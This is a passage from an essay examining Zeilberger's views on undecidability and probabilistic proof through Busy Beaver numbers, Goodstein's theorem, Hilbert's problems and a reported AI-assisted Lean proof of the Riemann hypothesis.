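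3. Apply this to "P stops on x". If P stops, F can prove it by reproducing the run. If P doesn't stop, F has no such proof, assuming that F proves only truths about programs. So we have solved the halting problem, which is impossible.

Therefore, for every computable function f, however fast it grows, some theorem of n symbols has no proof of f(n) symbols or fewer. There are infinitely many such theorems, since a program could handle finitely many exceptions by storing them in a table.

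In 1993 Zeilberger correctly wrote that "there exist" short theorems with arbitrarily long proofs. He called this a consequence of Gödel's incompleteness theorem and cited the 1936 paper in a footnote. By 2024 he had replaced "there exist" with "most".

"Most" doesn't follow. For any statement S, true or false, "0=0 or S" is a theorem with a proof hardly longer than S. The theorem itself is only a few symbols longer than S, so statements of this kind make up at least a fixed fraction of all long statements. The fraction may be small, so "most" could still be true, but "almost all" can't be. And we can learn little about the statements mathematicians choose to study by counting every grammatical one.

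The derivation also depends on the undecidability that Zeilberger dismisses, as any other proof would have to. If F settled every statement in its language, a computer could take all the statements with n symbols, search until it found a proof or disproof of each, and report the length of the longest. This would give a computable f. So proof lengths exceed every computable bound only because F leaves some statements unsettled.

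Zeilberger's practical claim in Opinion 66 doesn't depend on proofs that long. It requires only that some decidable questions take too long to answer, as with the 300-cell machines of the previous section, which can run for longer than anyone could wait.

Zeilberger's ultrafinitism makes this position harder to defend. He believes that a meaningful statement has a proof or a disproof, and that most meaningful statements have proofs too long for anyone to complete. Someone who distrusts numbers too large to construct should presumably also distrust proofs too long to construct. If those proofs don't exist, most of the statements he calls deep are meaningless by his own test.

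### Probability 1−ε

In June 2026, after reading a New York Times article about mathematicians and AI, Zeilberger wrote in Opinion 196 that computers will do all the non-trivial mathematics and that he hopes they will drop the human obsession with certainty. He argued that computers are only "a few orders" smarter than humans, so anything they can prove with certainty will also be trivial. He expects deep results to have probability 1−ε, where ε is a small number. He had earlier suggested 10^−100 in Opinion 137.

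For WZ identities, such a probability can have an exact meaning. To prove one, the computer has to solve a system of linear equations whose coefficients contain n. This can be very slow when n is a symbol and much faster when n is a number. In 1993 Zeilberger proposed trying a few numbers and stopping there if the system had a solution for each, because a random system with more equations than unknowns is unlikely to have one.

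We can sharpen his argument. If the system has no solution for symbolic n, then some determinant formed from its coefficients is a non-zero polynomial in n, and the system can have a solution at a particular number only if that polynomial is zero there. A polynomial of degree d is zero for at most d numbers. If d is 1,000 and we choose n at random from the first trillion whole numbers, an unsolvable system passes the test with probability at most one in a billion, and passes two independent tests with probability at most 10^−18. Passing at 1,001 different numbers would prove that the symbolic solution exists, but two random tests are enough for near-certainty.

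The method works because we can put an upper bound on how many numbers give a misleading result. Nobody knows a similar bound for Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If the conjecture has a single exception, random testing will almost certainly miss it. Zeilberger imagined a paper from about 2100 announcing that Goldbach's conjecture is true with probability above 0.99999 "in a certain precise sense", and that $10 billion would pay for complete certainty. He didn't say what that sense would be.

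He also proposed that a result deduced from two priced theorems should carry the sum of their prices. The error probabilities can add up too, so a result that relies on 100,000 theorems, each with a 0.00001 chance of being wrong, may have no guarantee.

Numerical evidence without such a bound has misled mathematicians. In *Death of proof greatly exaggerated*, Aaronson recalls the "Horgan surface". Two mathematicians named it after John Horgan, a journalist whose article on the death of proof had annoyed them. Computations strongly suggested that this minimal surface existed, but there is a rigorous proof that it doesn't.

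Software bugs are another source of error. In *Feedback to Opinion 94*, Arthan agreed with Zeilberger that computers calculate far more reliably than people, but objected that the designers of systems like Maple and Mathematica did not have assurance in mind. If the software has even a one-in-a-billion chance of a relevant fault, 10^−100 understates the probability that the result is wrong.

### Andrews, De Toffoli and Granville

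George Andrews, who had used the WZ method in his own research, answered the 1993 essay when a journal reprinted it. He found "not one scintilla of evidence" in Zeilberger's work for the change Zeilberger predicted (Zeilberger and Andrews, 1994, *Theorems for a price*). He said Zeilberger would need to produce identities that his computer had discovered, that mattered outside the study of identities, and that were too complicated for his algorithm to prove. The last condition matters most because only such identities would show that the cost of proof forces anyone to give up rigour.

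Zeilberger (1996), in *Opinion 10*, responded instead to an example in Andrews's reply. Adding up the first 500,000 terms of the series 4(1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − …) gives a number whose sixth decimal differs from that of π, although the next ten decimals are right. A computer had found this pattern and humans had explained it. Zeilberger reported that Gert Almkvist could get essentially the same explanation from one line of Maple. The error is 1/N − 1/(4N³) + …, where N is the number of terms, and for N = 500,000 the first two terms are 2 × 10^−6 and 2 × 10^−18, so each changes only a digit or two. This is a good reply to the view that only humans can explain things, but it is no evidence that rigour will become too expensive, because the computer found the explanation easily.

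A better test was a conjecture of Andrews's own, made with David Robbins, about counting certain symmetrical stacks of cubes. Zeilberger, Manuel Kauers and Christoph Koutschan wrote a proof "modulo a finite amount of routine calculations". Zeilberger (2009), in *Abstract of Doron Zeilberger's Feb. 19, 2009, Talk*, says that one journal would take it only under a different title, so they withdrew it and published it elsewhere. By their own account, it impressed nobody. About a year and a half after that attempt, they had a rigorous proof, which they presented in *A Proof Of George Andrews' and David Robbins' q-TSPP Conjecture* (Koutschan, Kauers and Zeilberger, 2011).

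The philosopher Silvia De Toffoli questions whether ordinary proofs give certainty. In *Proofs for a Price* (2024), she notes that mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's faulty proof of the four-colour theorem for eleven years, and that Vladimir Voevodsky discovered more than ten years after publication that one of his results was false. Zeilberger agrees that human proofs are unreliable. In *Doron Zeilberger's 113rd Opinion* (2011), he said he was surer of the Riemann hypothesis and Goldbach's conjecture than of Fermat's Last Theorem, whose long proof might contain errors.

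De Toffoli draws the opposite lesson, that computers will make mathematics more rigorous. Referees spent years on Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, and ended up 99% sure it was correct. Hales and his collaborators then had a computer verify the whole proof. In another project, volunteers formalised most of a difficult proof by Peter Scholze in six months. She concedes that formal verification still doesn't give complete certainty, because the software may have bugs and the theorem may be mistranslated into code. In her parody of Zeilberger's forecast, a paper from about 2050 announces a carefully checked proof of Goldbach's conjecture and estimates that formal verification would cost $1 million.

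Zeilberger replied that De Toffoli is "unfortunately" right about tomorrow, but that his own vision will win the day after tomorrow. Neither forecast has a firm date, so the reply is hard to test. The case of the Kepler conjecture supports De Toffoli's view, since Hales had a proof that the referees were 99% sure of and still went to the trouble of having a computer verify it.

Granville's essay on computer proof compares checking by the mathematical community with checking by machine. Zeilberger wrote in Opinion 189 that its concerns would be "moot and even laughable" in 100 years. That August he linked to further comments from Granville, calling them interesting and adding no rebuttal. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Mathematical Proof Is a Social Compact* (2023), Granville says that mathematicians gain much of their understanding by struggling with proofs. A few random tests can make us almost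 sure that an identity is true without giving us any idea why. Zeilberger's example of a computer explaining something, the calculation about π, was a symbolic derivation rather than a random test.

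## How often undecidability reaches the problems mathematicians work on

Zeilberger could be wrong about meaning and still be right that undecidability hardly ever hinders mathematicians. It does hinder people who study Busy Beaver numbers, a subject he dismissed in Opinion 155.

### Busy Beaver numbers

BB(n) is the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with n states can take before halting, if it starts on a tape full of 0s and writes only 0s and 1s. Machines that run forever don't count. Here is a machine with two states, A and B:

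- In state A, reading 0: write 1, move right, switch to B.
- In state A, reading 1: write 1, move left, switch to B.
- In state B, reading 0: write 1, move left, switch to A.
- In state B, reading 1: halt.

This two-state machine halts on its sixth step, and no other runs longer before halting, so BB(2) = 6. Aaronson's *The Busy Beaver Frontier* counts (4n+1)^(2n) machines with n states, which is 6,561 for n = 2 and about 17 trillion for n = 5.

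In *Feedback by Nicholas Drozd* (2022), Drozd tried to persuade Zeilberger that the Busy Beaver problem was his kind of problem. For each n there are only finitely many n-state machines, and computers found every value we know. Nobody suspected that a five-state machine could run for 47,176,870 steps and then halt until a computer search found one in 1989.

But no general method gives an upper limit on the running time. Suppose we could compute a number f(n) that was at least BB(n) for every n. We could then find out whether an n-state machine halts by running it for f(n) steps. If it was still running after that, it would never stop. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible even for machines that start with a blank tape, because a machine can begin by writing its own input. Drozd concludes that computers may find a few more values than humans can, but will soon get stuck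 too.

This is a problem for Opinion 125, which proposes asking only whether a machine halts in fewer than N steps. If the answer is no, we can conclude that an n-state machine never halts, but only if N is larger than BB(n), and no algorithm can compute a large enough N for every n. Zeilberger's limit on memory gives a computable N, but it changes the question, because a machine that runs out of cells might have halted if it had more.

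Drozd slightly overstates how finite the problem is. "BB(5) = 47,176,870" means that some five-state machine halts at that step and that every five-state machine still running after it will run forever. The second claim covers infinitely many steps, so by the standard of Opinion 155 it had no meaning until someone proved it. The online collaboration BBchallenge proved it in 2024, according to Aaronson's *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large*, and the proof-checking software Rocq has verified the result.

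Nobody knows BB(6). The best lower bound in BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* is 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8, which a contributor called mxdys established in June 2025. The expression 10↑↑8 means a tower of eight 10s, each the exponent of the one below. A second tower contains as many 10s as the value of the first, and a third contains as many as the value of the second. BB(6) is larger than the value of the third. No computer could run the record-holding machine to the end, so mxdys had to prove by reasoning that it halts. This is the kind of finite symbolic proof Zeilberger likes, but it is about a number far too large for him to believe in.

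Finding BB(6) also requires settling whether a six-state machine called Antihydra halts. In effect, it starts with 8 and repeatedly multiplies by 3/2, rounding down: 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135 and so on. It halts if at any point there have been more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. If odd and even numbers come up like heads and tails, it is extremely unlikely ever to halt, but nobody has proved that it won't.

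Drozd gave Zeilberger a similar puzzle that needs only four states. Take a whole number n and stop if it is a multiple of 3. Otherwise write it as 3k + r, where r is 1 or 2, and replace it with 5k + r + 3. Starting from 2, this gives 5, 10, 19, 34 and so on, up to 6,144, which is a multiple of 3. In 2022 nobody knew how to prove that every starting number eventually leads to a multiple of 3. John Conway proved in 1972 that no algorithm answers every question of this general type. His theorem doesn't imply that either of these two questions is independent of ZFC, since they may just be hard.

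For larger n, ZFC cannot prove the value of BB(n). Suppose a machine like M, which searches ZF for a contradiction, has n states. If ZFC could prove the value of BB(n), it could also prove that the machine was still running after BB(n) steps and therefore never halts, which is impossible if ZFC is consistent.

People have competed to make such machines small. In 2016 Aaronson announced the first explicit one, with 7,918 states, in *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*. It relied on a statement by the logician Harvey Friedman, and a proof of that statement's independence has still not been published. By August 2025 the record was 432 states. Four improvements in October 2026, most of them made or formalised with the help of ChatGPT or Claude, brought it down to 215, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*. The rules for a 215-state machine fit into about half a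 kilobyte.

The first value that ZFC can't determine lies in the range from BB(6) to BB(215). Aaronson conjectured in 2020 that it was at most BB(20). After the new bound on BB(6), he wondered whether to say 7, 8 or 9 instead. When a reader asked why, he answered "Truthfully I have no idea", but said that he should adjust his guess downwards. All the machines we know to be independent of ZFC were designed for that purpose.

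### Goodstein's theorem

Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, is much weaker than ZFC. It fails to prove some theorems that don't mention programs or consistency. Reuben Goodstein proved one of these in 1944, using infinite ordinals.

A Goodstein sequence starts with a whole number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way. To get the next term, we replace every 2 with a 3 and subtract 1. We then write the result in the same way using powers of 3, replace every 3 with a 4, subtract 1 again, and so on. Starting from 3 = 2 + 1, we get 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4 = 2², we get 3³ − 1 = 26, then 41, 60, 83, 109. This second sequence keeps growing for a very long time and takes more than 10^121,000,000 steps to reach 0. Goodstein's theorem is that every such sequence eventually reaches 0.

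The proof replaces the base with ω, the first infinite ordinal. (Ordinals extend the counting numbers beyond the finite ones.) The sequence that starts at 4 then becomes:

- 4 = 2² becomes ω^ω.
- 26 = 2·3² + 2·3 + 2 becomes ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2.
- 41 = 2·4² + 2·4 + 1 becomes ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1.
- 60 = 2·5² + 2·5 becomes ω²·2 + ω·2.

Changing the base doesn't change the ordinal, and subtracting 1 makes it smaller. A decreasing sequence of ordinals can't go on forever, so the numbers must reach 0. This argument works in ZFC, but Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that Peano arithmetic, if consistent, cannot prove the theorem.

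Peano arithmetic can prove that the sequence ends for any particular starting number, but it can't prove that the sequence ends for every starting number. A finitist could treat the ordinals above as strings of symbols, with mechanical rules for comparing them. But he would still need to know that every decreasing sequence of these strings ends, and the usual reason for believing this comes from the theory of infinite sets. So Goodstein's theorem is a difficult case for Zeilberger's view that mathematics can do without infinity, although he might answer that he has no use for a sequence with 10^121,000,000 steps.

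### Diophantine equations

Mathematicians were working on Hilbert's tenth problem long before anyone suspected that it was undecidable. Matiyasevich and his predecessors proved that no general procedure can solve it, and also showed how to write, for any program, a polynomial equation that has a solution in whole numbers exactly when the program halts. BusyBeaverWiki mentions an equation, constructed by Merlin Carl and Boris Moroz in 2012, that has a solution only if a theory closely related to ZFC is inconsistent. If ZFC is consistent, the equation has no solution, but ZFC can't prove that it has none.

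Limiting the powers in the equation helps less than one might hope. Take x³y = 7. We can introduce new unknowns u = x² and v = ux, so that the equation becomes vy = 7. All three conditions hold exactly when

(u − x²)² + (v − ux)² + (vy − 7)² = 0,

which has degree 4. The same trick works for every polynomial equation, so no algorithm handles all equations of degree 4. For degree 2, Carl Ludwig Siegel did find one.

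Matiyasevich's theorem limits a central part of number theory, but number theorists seldom need one method for every equation. They usually study a single equation or a highly structured family, as Wiles did with Fermat's, and the theorem doesn't identify which equations they should give up on.

### High-school algebra and machine learning

Gheorghiu (2025) argues in *High-School Algebra and the Limits of AI* that incompleteness matters for artificial intelligence. He begins with Tarski's question of whether the eleven rules for addition, multiplication and powers taught at school, such as x + y = y + x, imply every true equation about positive whole numbers using only these operations.

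Alex Wilkie found one that they don't. Let A = 1 + x, B = 1 + x + x² and C = 1 − x + x². Then AC = 1 + x³ and BC = 1 + x² + x⁴, and Wilkie's equation is

(A^y + B^y)^x · ((AC)^x + (BC)^x)^y = (A^x + B^x)^y · ((AC)^y + (BC)^y)^x.

Factoring out the powers of C turns both sides into (A^y + B^y)^x · (A^x + B^x)^y · C^(xy). Written out, the equation uses only 1 + x³ and 1 + x² + x⁴, with no minus signs. But the proof needs C, which contains a minus sign, and the eleven rules don't cover subtraction. R. Gurevič later proved that no finite list of such equations would be enough.

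It's a lovely example, but anyone allowed to use subtraction can prove the equation in a few lines. A mathematician or a computer would use more axioms.

Gheorghiu's other example involves machine learning directly. In 2019 Shai Ben-David and colleagues described a learner that sees random points between 0 and 1. The points come from an unknown distribution that is concentrated on finitely many values. The learner has to choose a finite set that captures nearly all of the probability. If the continuum hypothesis is true, some learning rule succeeds at this, but ZFC alone can't prove that one exists. (Gheorghiu's article states the implication backwards.)

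Gheorghiu concludes that whether we can solve a learning problem may depend on "mathematical metaphysics". But a "learning rule" here is any mathematical function, even one that no computer could calculate, and the difficulty comes from having a continuum of possible points. A computer that stores numbers to a fixed number of digits has only finitely many points, so the learner can choose all of them and the problem becomes trivial. Zeilberger's complaint about infinity is a strong objection in this case.

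### How common independence is

Paulson thinks the main consequence of incompleteness for mathematics is that the subject, unlike Euclidean geometry, is inexhaustible, and he is glad of it.

Friedman has spent decades looking for natural statements about finite objects that need axioms much stronger than ZFC, and he expects such statements to become important. Yet in 1999 he conjectured that every theorem about finite objects in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, has a proof in a weak fragment of Peano arithmetic. If he is right, even Fermat's Last Theorem doesn't need Peano arithmetic's full strength. The conjecture is evidence that independence has been rare in practice, but journals publish what people manage to prove, so statements that need new axioms would mostly be missing from them.

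The complexity theorist Avi Wigderson has argued that mathematicians should care about which questions have efficient methods of solution, as well as which have any method at all. His argument is close to what Zeilberger said about intractability in Opinion 66, but it does not include Zeilberger's claim that undecidable statements are meaningless.

We can also make a crude count using the 23 problems that Hilbert published in 1900, since he chose them without knowing about incompleteness. The first, the continuum hypothesis, turned out to be independent of ZFC, and the tenth, on Diophantine equations, turned out to be undecidable. The second asked for a proof that arithmetic is consistent, and Gödel's second theorem rules out the kind of proof that Hilbert came to want. Three out of 23 is not negligible, but those three concern infinite sets, a general method for deciding whether equations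 have solutions, and the axioms of arithmetic. The Riemann hypothesis, part of the eighth problem, is still open, but nobody has shown that undecidability is the reason.

### The Riemann hypothesis and P versus NP

In 2019 Aaronson wrote that nobody knew whether the Riemann hypothesis or P versus NP was independent of the usual axioms. It was reasonable then to worry that either might be.

The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a claim about every whole number that a computer can check one case at a time. Jeffrey Lagarias found a simple version. Let σ(n) be the sum of the divisors of n, and let H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. The hypothesis is true exactly when

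σ(n) ≤ H + e^H · ln H

for every n. When n = 12, the left side is 28 and the right side is about 28.3. A program can test each n in turn and halt if the inequality fails. Using a different version, Matiyasevich, Stefan O'Rear and Aaronson built a 744-state Turing machine that halts only if the hypothesis is false.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. It is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Alpöge says he guided the approach, but that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct after several independent checking programs accepted it. Two of those programs come with proofs, relative to set theory, that they can't accept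 a false proof.

The number theorist Michael Rubinstein ran his own checks and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the result depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. He also checked a version of about 76,000 lines that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted with Claude on 25 November. It is more than 200 times shorter than the version released five days earlier, so the first proof found can be far longer than necessary.

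We now know that the 744-state machine never halts. We still don't know BB(744), and ZFC can't determine it, because that would also settle whether the 215-state machine halts. A single difficult machine is enough to prevent us from determining BB(n), even if most other machines with n states are manageable.

The proof also shows that the Riemann hypothesis is not independent of Lean's logic. That logic is somewhat stronger than ZFC because it in effect assumes some very large infinite sets, so a Lean proof isn't automatically a ZFC proof. Rocq's logic, used for the BB(5) proof, is also stronger than ZF, but according to BusyBeaverWiki that proof uses no technique that ZF couldn't reproduce. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis does at least imply that ZFC can't refute the hypothesis unless Lean's logic is inconsistent, because Lean can reproduce any argument in ZFC.

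The proof is fully rigorous, although Zeilberger thought in 2009 that we would probably have to accept one that wasn't. He correctly predicted that a computer would do much of the work.

P versus NP was still open in early December 2026, and Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, calls it the "Final Boss" of the mathematics we have cared about. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis gives no evidence about whether P versus NP is independent of ZFC. A demonstration that ZFC couldn't settle the Riemann hypothesis would have shown it to be true, as with Fermat's Last Theorem, because a single calculation could refute either statement if it were false. The same reasoning doesn't work for P ≠ NP, which means that for every program and every polynomial time limit, there is some input on which the program is wrong or too slow. Refuting it requires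 a program that works on every input within such a limit, and a single calculation can't establish that.
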